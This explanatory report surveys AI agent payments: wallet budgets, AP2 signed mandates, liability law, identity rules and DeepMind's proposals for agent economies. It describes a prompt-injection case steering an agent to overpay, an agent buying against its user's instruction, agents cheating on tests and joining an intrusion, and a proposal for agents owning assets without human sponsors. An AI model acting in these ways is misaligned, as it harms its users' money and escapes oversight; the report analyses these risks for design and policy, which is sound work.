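Stripe has moved in the same direction with Link, its consumer wallet. At first, a person had to review each request before the agent received a card number or other means of payment, as Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay* describes. Link now also lets people approve a budget, according to its *Give your agent a wallet you control*. Since 26 October, some agents have been able to spend a USDC balance in Link without approval for every purchase, according to Stablecoin Insider. People who shop through Muse, Meta's personal agent, still approve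 each total. At many shops, Muse then pays with a card number that works only for that purchase, according to Stripe.

Budgets work best where the principal already has clear rules. Christopher Waller, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, suggested in September 2026 that purchases between businesses may suit agents for this reason, according to PYMNTS's *Why the Fed Thinks B2B Payments Are Already Built for Agentic* (2026). The importer may already let an employee reorder cardboard boxes for up to $200 from either of two suppliers, and a wallet can enforce the same rule. But the wallet would allow the order even if the warehouse were already full of boxes, which the employee would notice.

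### Signed mandates in Google's Agent Payments Protocol

Normally, only the company that runs a wallet can see the wallet's limits. Google designed the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) so that the seller and the payment companies can also check what the user allowed. In April 2026, Google gave AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group best known for passkeys. The FIDO Alliance (2026) is developing it further in a working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa.

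AP2 records permission in digitally signed statements called mandates. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay. An open mandate sets limits for a future purchase, and a closed mandate approves one specific purchase.

If the user is present, she sees the final order and approves it herself. The version that Google released with the donation added purchases with no human present, and Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* gives the example of buying scarce tickets as soon as they go on sale. For the importer's translations, it would work like this:

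1. The importer approves her limits: German product descriptions, at most $100, by Friday. She signs an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate, which contain her agent's public key.
2. Her agent chooses a translation company, which sends back a signed order for 200 descriptions at $4.00.
3. The agent's software finds the open mandates that fit the order. It then signs closed mandates for exactly that order with the agent's own secret key.
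4. The seller's payment processor accepts or rejects the payment mandate and returns a signed receipt.

The stablecoin company Eco lists other limits an open mandate can contain, including allowed sellers, a range of dates and rules for repeat purchases. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that still leaves the agent time to finish.

### What a mandate proves about a person's intent

A valid mandate is good evidence that someone with the importer's key approved its limits and that nobody has changed them since. The closed mandate shows that someone with the agent's key approved the order. If the agent pays $120 under a $100 mandate, anyone who compares the payment with the mandate can see the error.

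The mandate doesn't prove that the importer read the limits or that they match what she asked for. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, imagines a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway, using shop access the user approved weeks earlier. The shop, the agent's provider and the payment service all have accurate records, but none of those records links the payment to the instruction not to buy.

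Luitel suggests keeping the user's original words next to the limits that software derives from them, and having the user approve those limits before the agent starts. In a dispute, an investigator could then see whether the software misinterpreted the user's words or the agent failed to follow them. Every company's records of the task would include the same short reference number so that they could be matched later.

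AP2's specification doesn't cover how an agent should choose among several open mandates. Suppose the importer has signed one for $100 of translation and another for $500 of shipping services. An agent paying $300 for translated customs forms could classify them as shipping. Under the specification, an agent also must not create overlapping mandates for one purchase unless it receives a receipt showing an error. A faulty agent could break this rule, so the payment company should keep its own running total.

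Mastercard has given the FIDO Alliance a companion standard to AP2 called Verifiable Intent. Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, explains that AP2 defines how people express permission, while Verifiable Intent defines how companies store and check that permission as evidence. Verifiable Intent can verify only what the user approved, which may differ from what the user intended. Luitel points out that AP2 also doesn't specify who bears a loss or how long each company must keep its records.

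### Valid signatures on bad decisions

Suppose a dishonest translation company adds hidden text to its listing that tells agents buyers must choose its $95 premium package. The importer's agent follows the instruction and signs closed mandates for $95, although another company would have done the job for $4.

The payment passes every check: the agent's signature is genuine, the order is for German product descriptions, and the $95 price is below the $100 limit. A signature shows who approved an order but not why, so it can't show that prompt injection changed the agent's decision before the agent signed.

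A spending limit of $5 would have kept the dishonest company from taking more than that, and a list of allowed sellers might have excluded it entirely. The importer could also have required her own approval for the final order. She would then have seen the $95, but she would have rejected it only if she knew the usual price, because the order doesn't show the offers her agent ignored.

### $100 through three hired agents

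Now suppose the importer wants finished German web pages and lets her agent spend up to $100 on them. Her agent hires a catalogue agent for the full amount. The catalogue agent hires a translation agent, which hires a proofreading agent, and each belongs to a different company.

| Payment | Amount | Who set the limit on the paying wallet |
|---|---|---|
| Importer's agent to catalogue agent | $100 | The importer |
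| Catalogue agent to translation agent | $80 | The catalogue company |
| Translation agent to proofreading agent | $30 | The translation company |

The importer's limit guarantees that her wallet loses no more than $100, but it doesn't control how the other companies spend the money after the first payment. If she allows payments only to companies in Europe, her wallet checks only the catalogue company, not the companies paid later. The limit also doesn't protect her files. The proofreading agent may receive descriptions of furniture she hasn't announced yet, and a leak could cost her much more than $100.

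(The three payments add up to $210, though the importer spent only $100. Totals of payments between agents will count the same money several times in this way.)

The risk is greater if the hired agents spend directly from her wallet. Suppose her agent gives each of the three a copy of its permission to spend up to $100. Each can obey its limit and the importer can still lose $300. Luitel's rule is that any authority passed to another agent must stay within the original limit. That limit has to apply to the agents' combined spending, not to each agent separately.

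Her agent could divide the budget in advance, for example into $20, $50 and $30. This keeps spending within the total, but the translation agent can't finish if it needs $55, even if the proofreader has $10 left over. The alternative is a shared balance that every agent's wallet checks before paying. This only works if the check also reserves the money. Otherwise, two agents could both see $40 left and each spend $30.

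AWS already tracks how much of a session's budget remains, so it could keep a shared balance for agents that pay through its service. But the three companies in the example may all use different wallets, which would have to check with one another to keep a shared balance. An open AP2 mandate is safer to pass around than a card number, because it contains the first agent's public key and a hired agent can't sign for the first agent. The hired agent can still ask the first agent to sign, though, and the first agent may agree too easily.

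### Who is answerable under US law

Visa sees four parties that might be responsible if an agent buys the wrong thing: the person who gave it the task, the platform that ran it, the company that built the model, and the merchant. The agent isn't on the list, because a program can't own money or pay damages.

Under the US federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract can't be denied legal effect merely because an "electronic agent" helped to make it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every state except New York has adopted, also lets two electronic agents form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed what they did. The importer therefore can't escape a $4.00 translation contract just because she never saw it.

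These laws treat an electronic agent as a tool. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, likewise treats a program as an instrument of the person who uses it, not as an agent in the legal sense. So purchases the importer set her software up to make will usually bind her. Private instructions may not help her much. If she told the model to spend no more than $100 but gave it a wallet that allows $500, an honest seller who received $300 would have had no way to know about the lower limit.

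The dishonest translation company is in a weaker position. A buyer can generally cancel a contract obtained by fraud, and text written to trick a buyer's agent looks like fraud on the buyer. But the importer would have to find the company and prove what happened, which could easily cost more than the $95.

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act also lets an individual cancel some purchases made by mistake, if the other party's electronic agent gave her no chance to correct the error. Its drafters had in mind people who mistype an order, and it is unclear whether the law would cover a mistake by the buyer's own software.

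*Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's highest court decided in 2020, shows how courts may reason about trades made by software. After a fault at the exchange Quoine, a trading program sold the cryptocurrency ether for about 250 times its market price. Quoine reversed the trades, and the court held that this broke its contract. To decide whether the seller had knowingly exploited a mistake, the judges looked at what its programmer knew when writing the program. That works for a program that follows fixed rules, but a developer often can't predict what a language model will do.

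In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger its chatbot had misinformed about discounts. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The case concerned bad advice, not a payment, but the same reasoning would make it hard for a company to blame its agent for a bad purchase.

The importer may also have a claim against the company that supplied her agent, but this depends on the contract between them, and software companies often limit what they owe. Insurance could cover some of the remaining loss. Researchers have proposed a framework called ARS for assessing the risk of transactions that agents carry out on their own (Fortune, 2026). They acknowledge that pricing the risk accurately will be the hard part.

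Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced in Congress on 21 July 2026, would generally require agents authorised to act for users to record their actions in real time. It would also direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to identify or develop standards for proving that a user gave an agent authority. According to Luitel, the bill wouldn't expressly require records that follow a whole transaction across companies. NIST's February 2026 draft would start with agents that work inside one organisation, which would leave chains of companies like the importer's for later.

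### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The European Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, covers software. It compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for purely financial losses, so it wouldn't cover $95 spent on a bad translation. The importer would have to rely on national contract law, or on payment law if she hadn't authorised the payment.

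EU payment law generally requires a bank to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, but it is hard to decide what counts as authorised. If the importer approved a $100 budget and the agent wasted $95 of it, the bank will probably argue that she authorised the payment. In June 2025, the European Banking Authority advised national regulators to treat some stablecoin transfers that companies make for customers as payment services, so some wallet companies may have similar duties to refund customers.

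UK law has comparable refund rules. Since October 2024, banks there have also had to reimburse many people who are deceived into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000. This covers consumers and very small businesses, but not stablecoin payments. The rules assume that the scammer deceived a person, and it isn't clear that deceiving the person's agent would count.

The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform in England and Wales, published the discussion paper *AI and the Law* in July 2025. The paper warns that nobody may be liable for some harm caused by autonomous systems. It raises the idea of giving some AI systems legal personality but does not recommend it. Legal personality would help a victim only if the system had money or insurance. For example, an uninsured agent with $5 in its wallet might never pay a victim the $95 it owed.

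### Reversing a payment

Outside the EU and UK, the payment method also affects whether the importer gets her money back. US law limits a consumer's loss from unauthorised card payments, often to $50, but the limits for debit payments don't cover business accounts. They also generally don't cover payments made by someone the consumer gave access to, until she tells the bank to stop that person's payments. Regulators would have to decide how this applies to software, but a consumer who gave an agent her debit card might not get a refund.

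Visa notes that the time limits and evidence rules for card disputes are based on people shopping at human speed, usually with one clear order to examine. There is no settled way to reverse payments that have passed through several agents.

Suppose the proofreading agent in the example delivers nothing. The importer's contract is with the catalogue company, which normally has to deliver the pages or return her money even if its own suppliers don't pay it back. She therefore doesn't need every payment to be undone, which would take refunds of $30, $80 and $100 from three companies. Because she relies on the company she hires, it makes sense to choose one with a reputation or assets to lose, even at a higher price.

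After a USDC payment settles, only the recipient can refund it. Circle can freeze USDC at a particular address, for instance under a court order, but freezing a thief's tokens doesn't return them to the victim.

Delaying settlement is easier than reversing it. Stablecoin Insider reports that when agents make purchases from the domain seller Atom, the buyer first authorises the amount and Atom takes it later. A day's delay between these steps would give the importer time to read her logs and cancel.

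### Whose identity to check

Rules against money laundering require financial companies to know their customers. A US bank has to collect a person's name, address, date of birth and identification number before opening an account. An agent has none of these, so the company identifies the person or business behind it. The GENIUS Act of 2025 extended these duties to US stablecoin issuers, but the news site Forkast notes that the act doesn't address payments started by AI.

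Anyone can create a blockchain wallet without going through a company that checks their identity. A token issuer identifies the customers who buy from it, but the tokens can then pass through many other wallets. If an agent had no owner, there would be nobody to identify.

Rules that depend on the size of a payment also work poorly for agents. US banks and money transmitters have to pass on the sender's details with transfers of $3,000 or more. An agent could send the same amount in 100,000 payments of 3 cents, so the company running its wallet has to look for suspicious patterns instead of large transfers.

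The catalogue company in the example probably doesn't need a money transmitter's licence, because US federal rules exempt businesses that pass on money only as part of providing another service. A company whose agent only forwarded other people's payments would find it harder to claim this exemption.

Since 2020, the UK has required companies that hold customers' crypto to check those customers' identities. An EU ban on anonymous accounts at crypto companies takes effect in July 2027. Neither rule gives a seller the name of the person behind the wallet that paid.

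### Companies that block agents

Some companies keep agents out because they can't tell whom the agents represent. *AI Agents Can Already Pay in Crypto* (Daodu, 2026) reports that Meta launched its AI agent Muse on 8 September 2026 and that Amazon blocked it about two weeks later. Amazon complained that Meta hadn't told it about the integration and that Muse didn't identify itself as an AI agent. Meta replied that Muse can't see passwords or payment details and that users approve every transaction.

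Both can be right, since the approval happens inside Muse, where Amazon can't verify it. Amazon may also have commercial reasons to block Muse, because it has its own shopping assistant and earns money from ads that an outside agent might ignore.

JPMorgan Chase has barred outside agents from its customers' accounts, citing the difficulty of verifying identity and the risk of liability. A bank has more reason for caution than a shop, because an agent that gets into an account might be able to take everything in it. A customer can still move, say, $100 to a separate wallet for the agent, which keeps the agent out of the account and limits the possible loss to that amount.

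The identity company Proof hopes to change these companies' minds with a protocol called x401. It lets a website require proof of who an agent represents, checked against a government document and a biometric signature, before approving a transaction. Amazon would then know whose agent was shopping, but it would still need something like an AP2 mandate, which has its own limits, to find out whether that person wanted the purchase.

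## Google DeepMind's proposal for a separate agent economy

Amazon blocked Muse only from its own shop, but other shops, banks and wallet companies are making similar decisions. Together, these decisions determine how closely agents' trade connects with everyone else's. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, argues that people should design this connection instead of letting it develop by accident. It calls a set of linked markets in which agents trade with one another a "sandbox economy". In software, a sandbox is a closed environment for running programs safely.

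### Planned or accidental, open or closed

An agent economy can be designed or can arise on its own. It can also be more or less permeable, depending on how much events inside it can affect the human economy and events outside can affect it.

A closed test market is both planned and sealed. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (2026), for example, describes a simulated town in which 100 agents keep an economy going for weeks. Other cases fall elsewhere:

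| Agent economy | How it arose | How value reaches the human economy |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated town | By design | It doesn't, because the money exists only in the simulation |
| A company's credits for using its own computers | By design | Indirectly, through the work the computers do |
| Project Deal | By design | Directly, because employees exchanged real belongings |
| x402 | Coinbase designed the protocol, but nobody planned the trade | Directly, because sellers can exchange USDC for dollars |

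An economy can be more permeable than its designers intended. OpenAI meant to keep its test agents apart, but about 700 of them joined an intrusion into another company.

Tomašev and colleagues recommend neither a fully sealed agent economy nor a fully open one. A fully sealed economy would be useless, since agents have to affect the outside world to be worth running. An unplanned, fully open economy would amount to agents taking part in the existing one, which is where the researchers think current trends lead. They also point out that no single company or government controls permeability. For example, if one wallet company made it hard to turn agents' earnings into dollars, its customers could move to another.

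### An auction with equal budgets

One proposed mechanism gives every person's agent the same amount of a special currency and lets the agents bid for shared resources, such as computing time or access to data. It is based on the work of the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who imagined using an auction to divide resources fairly.

Suppose a public computing centre has 120 hours of processor time and 120 searches of a private database to share among the furniture importer, a biologist and a student. Each person's agent gets 100 credits. The auctioneer raises the price of whichever good the agents request too much of and lowers the price of the other until both sell out. Both prices settle at 1.25 credits, so each agent can buy 80 hours, 80 searches or a mix totalling 80.

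| | Value of an hour | Value of a search | Purchase | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importer | $1 | $3 | 80 searches | $240 |
| Biologist | $3 | $1 | 80 hours | $240 |
| Student | $2 | $2 | 40 hours, 40 searches | $160 |

If the centre had given each person 40 hours and 40 searches, each share would have been worth $160 to its owner. The auction makes the importer and the biologist $80 better off and leaves the student no worse off.

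The result also passes Dworkin's envy test, because nobody would rather have someone else's purchases and leftover credits. The importer values her own purchase at $240, the student's at $160 and the biologist's at $80. The student values all three at $160.

### What equal budgets leave unequal

The auction equalises what people can spend but not how much they benefit. The student gains $80 less than the others, which Dworkin's approach allows because the difference comes from what people want.

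A difference that comes from having a better agent is harder to accept. Suppose the student buys an agent that gets twice as much out of every hour and search, making each worth $4 to him. He still values an hour and a search equally, so he buys the same things at the same prices, but they are now worth $320 to him. The result still passes the envy test, because the test compares only purchases, not what each agent can do with them.

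A better agent may also bid better. If the importer's agent misunderstands her needs and spends 50 credits on each good, the student's agent can spend all its credits on searches, and the prices stay the same. The importer gets 40 hours and 40 searches, worth $160 to her instead of $240. This time the result fails the envy test, because she would prefer the student's 80 searches.

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge both advantages. They also note that the auction leaves out people who have no agent or don't want one to bid for them, so those people would need another way to get a share.

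### Markets with a public goal

The same researchers propose "mission economies", in which agents earn money for work towards a goal such as reducing pollution. The idea of directing markets this way comes from the economist Mariana Mazzucato. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes how a mission economy could work for science, where agents can produce ideas easily but laboratories can test only a few.

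One mechanism in the proposal is an advance market commitment, a promise to pay for something useful that doesn't exist yet. Suppose it costs $1 million to test a treatment for a tropical disease, the treatment has a one in ten chance of working, and the countries affected could pay $4 million for it. The expected income is $400,000, so an agent seeking profit would propose something else. If a foundation promises another $8 million for a treatment that works, the expected income rises to $1.2 million.

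A smart contract can't observe an experiment, so someone still has to establish that the treatment works. Tomašev and colleagues would have laboratory instruments sign their measurements, and would hold back part of the reward until an independent laboratory repeated the result. They would choose that laboratory at random so that it couldn't agree in advance to share the money. A signature would show only which instrument made a measurement, so someone would also have to check that the instrument held the right sample.

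Some discoveries take decades to prove useful. The researchers suggest paying for these later, once people can see what was valuable, and letting investors buy a share of any future reward so that the work can start now. They admit that nobody has an objective way to measure the impact of a scientific idea.

Rich institutions would have an advantage in this market. For example, laboratories could sell records of failed experiments so that others don't repeat them, but each seller would have to lock up a deposit in case it had fabricated the records. Small laboratories may not be able to tie up that money.

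*Virtual Agent Economies* also cites objections to missions in general. Kirchherr and colleagues (2023) criticise mission policies for relying on top-down control, favouring chosen industries and causing unintended harm. For example, a mission to protect the environment could slow growth in poorer countries. Agents could make these problems worse by very efficiently pursuing a badly chosen measure, such as the number of trees planted, which gives them no reason to water the trees.

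### Proving who is behind an agent

Equal budgets give people a reason to register more than once. If the student in the example registered twice, he would have 200 of the 400 credits. Prices would rise to about 1.67 credits, and he would get 60 hours and 60 searches, worth $240. The importer's and biologist's shares would each fall from $240 to $180.

Tomašev and colleagues would therefore require proof that each budget belongs to a different person, such as an iris scan or confirmation from people the system has already verified. Agents would also carry signed credentials. For example, a marketplace could certify that a translation agent had completed 500 jobs. A buyer could then check the signature and decide whether to trust the marketplace.

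The proposal includes three levels of review for supervising trade. Software would watch every transaction, a second set of automated systems could freeze suspicious payments while gathering evidence, and people would handle the hardest cases. If agents made a million payments a day, the first level flagged one in a thousand, and the second resolved 95 percent of those, people would have 50 cases a day to review. At 100 million payments a day, they would have 5,000, unless the software improved.

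The researchers suggest treating a group of coordinated agents as one entity when assigning legal responsibility, much as the law treats a company. A later paper, *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), adds the stricter condition that an agent's identity be tied to its owner's verified legal identity before the agent can trade. Agents would also put down deposits before taking on risky tasks.

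In a long chain of agents, the importer can't watch a proofreading agent that her own agent didn't hire. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev and colleagues suggest that each agent check the one it hired and send a signed report up the chain. The importer would then rely on the catalogue agent's ability to supervise others, which an outside auditor could certify.

### How a crash could spread

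The researchers' main example of the danger of fast markets is the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden collapse in US share prices that they link to automated trading. If an open agent economy failed in the same way, people who had never used an agent could lose money. More recent evidence suggests that agents could make such a crash worse. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) describes an audit in which 400 agents whose model sold when prices fell deepened a crash of the 2010 size from 9.2 to 17.3 percent, without any attacker.

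A boundary can help by reducing the number of connections. Suppose each failing agent deals with 20 healthy ones, and each of those has a 4 percent chance of failing as a result. One failure then causes 0.8 more on average, and the total comes to about

1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5

If the chance rises to 6 percent, each failure causes 1.2 more, and the failures can spread through the whole market. Cutting the connections from 20 to 10 would bring that number back down to 0.6.

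This works only for failures that pass from one agent to the next. Agents built on the same model can all make the same mistake at once, even if they never trade. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Federal Reserve researchers Nagaraj and Lee (2026) conclude that dividing agents into separate groups affects how failures spread, but that only preventing failures or removing what the agents have in common reduces the minimum level of risk.

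Bad behaviour can also spread inside a sealed economy. Clark reports that in the Google DeepMind test where agents cheated at maths problems, the trick first spread through a shared library of successful submissions.

*Distributional AGI Safety* proposes software that would respond to such cases automatically. If trading suddenly sped up, the software could first raise fees or slow down the agents involved, then pause everything except essential activity. The market's own rules could also cause some failures. *Intelligent AI Delegation* describes a failed job that passes from one barely qualified agent to another, using up resources each time. It suggests waiting periods and higher fees for jobs that keep changing hands.

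### Better agents and lost jobs

A market can also do harm without crashing. In Project Deal, a stronger model gained its user only a few dollars per deal, but over thousands of deals a year that would add up to a large sum. Tomašev and colleagues worry about a feedback loop in which rich people and companies buy better agents, which make them richer still.

They consider this, together with job losses, perhaps the most serious risk of an open agent economy. A separate currency would do little to prevent job losses. If agents inside the boundary can translate product descriptions and sell them outside, human translators face the same competition whatever the agents use to pay one another. The researchers mainly propose addressing job losses outside the market, by training people to work with AI and strengthening unemployment support.

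### Can market rules keep agents safe?

*Distributional AGI Safety* gives a more ambitious reason for building such markets. Human-level general intelligence might first appear in a network of specialised agents, none of which could do everything alone, and developers could miss it because they test models one at a time. Tomašev and colleagues propose using the market as a safety measure by rewarding careful agents and taxing harmful activity.

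One option is a tiny tax on every interaction. A tax of a tenth of a cent would have added $2,400 to the cost of the 2.4 million requests that Anthropic's agents sent in one run. It would also raise the price of the importer's March shipping data by half, so it could discourage the small purchases that x402 makes possible.

Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, examines whether market forces restrain agents. In this economic model, an agent values its company's profit but also a score it can raise by cheating, such as a test result. It divides its computing time between the two. It stops cheating more when

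m × (extra profit from useful work) = extra score from cheating

where m is the share of profit that people can expect to keep. If a disaster that hits every company has probability q and leaves a fraction ρ of their income, then

m = 1 − q + ρq

Prices limit cheating to some extent. When many agents cheat, companies have less use for workers, and wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining useful work more profitable, which gives agents a reason to do more of it.

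But cheating also makes a disaster more likely. If a disaster would leave 40 percent of income, raising its probability from 10 to 50 percent lowers m from 0.94 to 0.70. Useful work then pays about a quarter less, while the score from cheating stays the same, so agents cheat more. The economy can therefore settle at either a low or a high level of cheating.

Pinter asked AI models to guess plausible numbers. Their central estimates led to a single outcome with relatively little cheating, but the worse scenarios had much larger losses. The useful result is that market incentives may be weakest when agents' misconduct is already widespread, so a market designer shouldn't count on prices to stop it.

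Checking agents more closely may also achieve less than expected. In Pinter's model, when all companies do it, wages rise and useful work becomes less profitable, which partly offsets the improvement. Moving some spending from new AI capacity to checking can still make people better off.

### Can credits stay separate from dollars?

*Virtual Agent Economies* suggests a special currency for agents, partly to protect against financial trouble. Agents could exchange it for ordinary money under some human oversight, but the proposal does not specify an exchange rate.

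Any exchange of credits for money would change the equal-budget auction. Each credit is worth $2.40 to the importer and the biologist, and $1.60 to the student. Suppose a trading firm values every hour and search at $10. If it offers $2.50 per credit before the auction, all three people gain by selling. The firm spends $750 and gets all the hours and searches, which are worth $2,400 to it. The credits have become a cash payment of $250 to each person, and the biologist's research doesn't happen.

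The computing centre could ban the sale of credits, but the importer could still run her 80 searches for the firm and charge it dollars. To prevent that, the centre would have to check what people use the searches for, which is practical for a few laboratories but much harder for millions of agents.

If the operator lets people exchange credits for dollars, it has to decide how to set the rate. It could promise to buy back credits at $1 each, but it would need enough dollars to do so. With 10 million credits in circulation and $2 million in reserve, it would run out once people returned a fifth of the credits. Limiting buybacks to 100,000 credits a day would give it at least 20 days to respond, though news of the limit might make people rush to sell. If the operator lets buyers and sellers set the rate instead, it needs no reserve, but anyone holding credits loses money when the rate falls.

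*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* considers a third kind of currency, "stablecredits" backed by computing power. A credit that always buys an hour of processor time can't trade far below the market price of that hour, because people would buy cheap credits and resell the hours. The credit would therefore keep its value in computing time, but its dollar value could change. A chip shortage outside the agent economy would immediately affect prices inside it.

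A boundary can therefore slow the movement of money, which gives people time to react. But it can't stop dollars from influencing what happens inside as long as the resources there are worth dollars.

### Have open payments already settled the matter?

Agents mostly use existing currencies for small purchases over the web. A translation agent, for example, has to pay for its model and server in dollars, so USDC is more useful to it than credits it can spend only inside one market. Buyers would also have to obtain those credits before they could hire it. A closed currency would have to offer enough to make up for this inconvenience.

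But the open system is still small. TRM Labs counted about $52.7 million in x402 payments over sixteen months, far too little for a failure there to cause a wider financial crisis. Banks, laboratories and cloud companies can still set their own conditions for dealing with agents. Tomašev and colleagues expect openness to differ between sectors. They suggest that agents in riskier sectors may have to prove themselves in a sealed market first.

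The proposal recommends starting with supervised trials, such as managing a university's energy supply, a city's delivery robots or a farming district's water. These are good places to start because whoever controls the power or water can require agents to use its currency and follow its rules. A successful trial would show that the auction works under those conditions, but not that a boundary would hold if agents could trade elsewhere.

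### Agents as owners

Xu proposes nearly the opposite, with agents as the economic equals of humans. They would create their own identities, own assets and make binding agreements without a human sponsor. They would use their earnings to bid for processors and electricity, and smart contracts would enforce the deals. Xu argues that people can't supervise millions of agents by hand, and that agents will remain tools as long as they depend on a person's bank account.

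The first argument is a good reason to automate supervision, but it doesn't show that agents need to own anything. *AESP* (2026) describes a system in which agents trade at machine speed while software enforces limits that a person has set.

Ownership also makes it harder to hold anyone responsible. Under *Distributional AGI Safety*, a victim could find the agent's legal owner. Xu acknowledges that nobody can imprison an agent or meaningfully fine it, and relies instead on contracts and a permanent record of its conduct. Agents could also use their reputation as security for a loan.

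The risk of losing a good record could give an established agent a reason to repay a loan. If its record earned it an extra $2 a day for the next year, losing the record would cost it about $730, more than it would gain by keeping a $500 loan. A new agent has no such record to lose, and if it kept the money, the lender would have nobody to sue.
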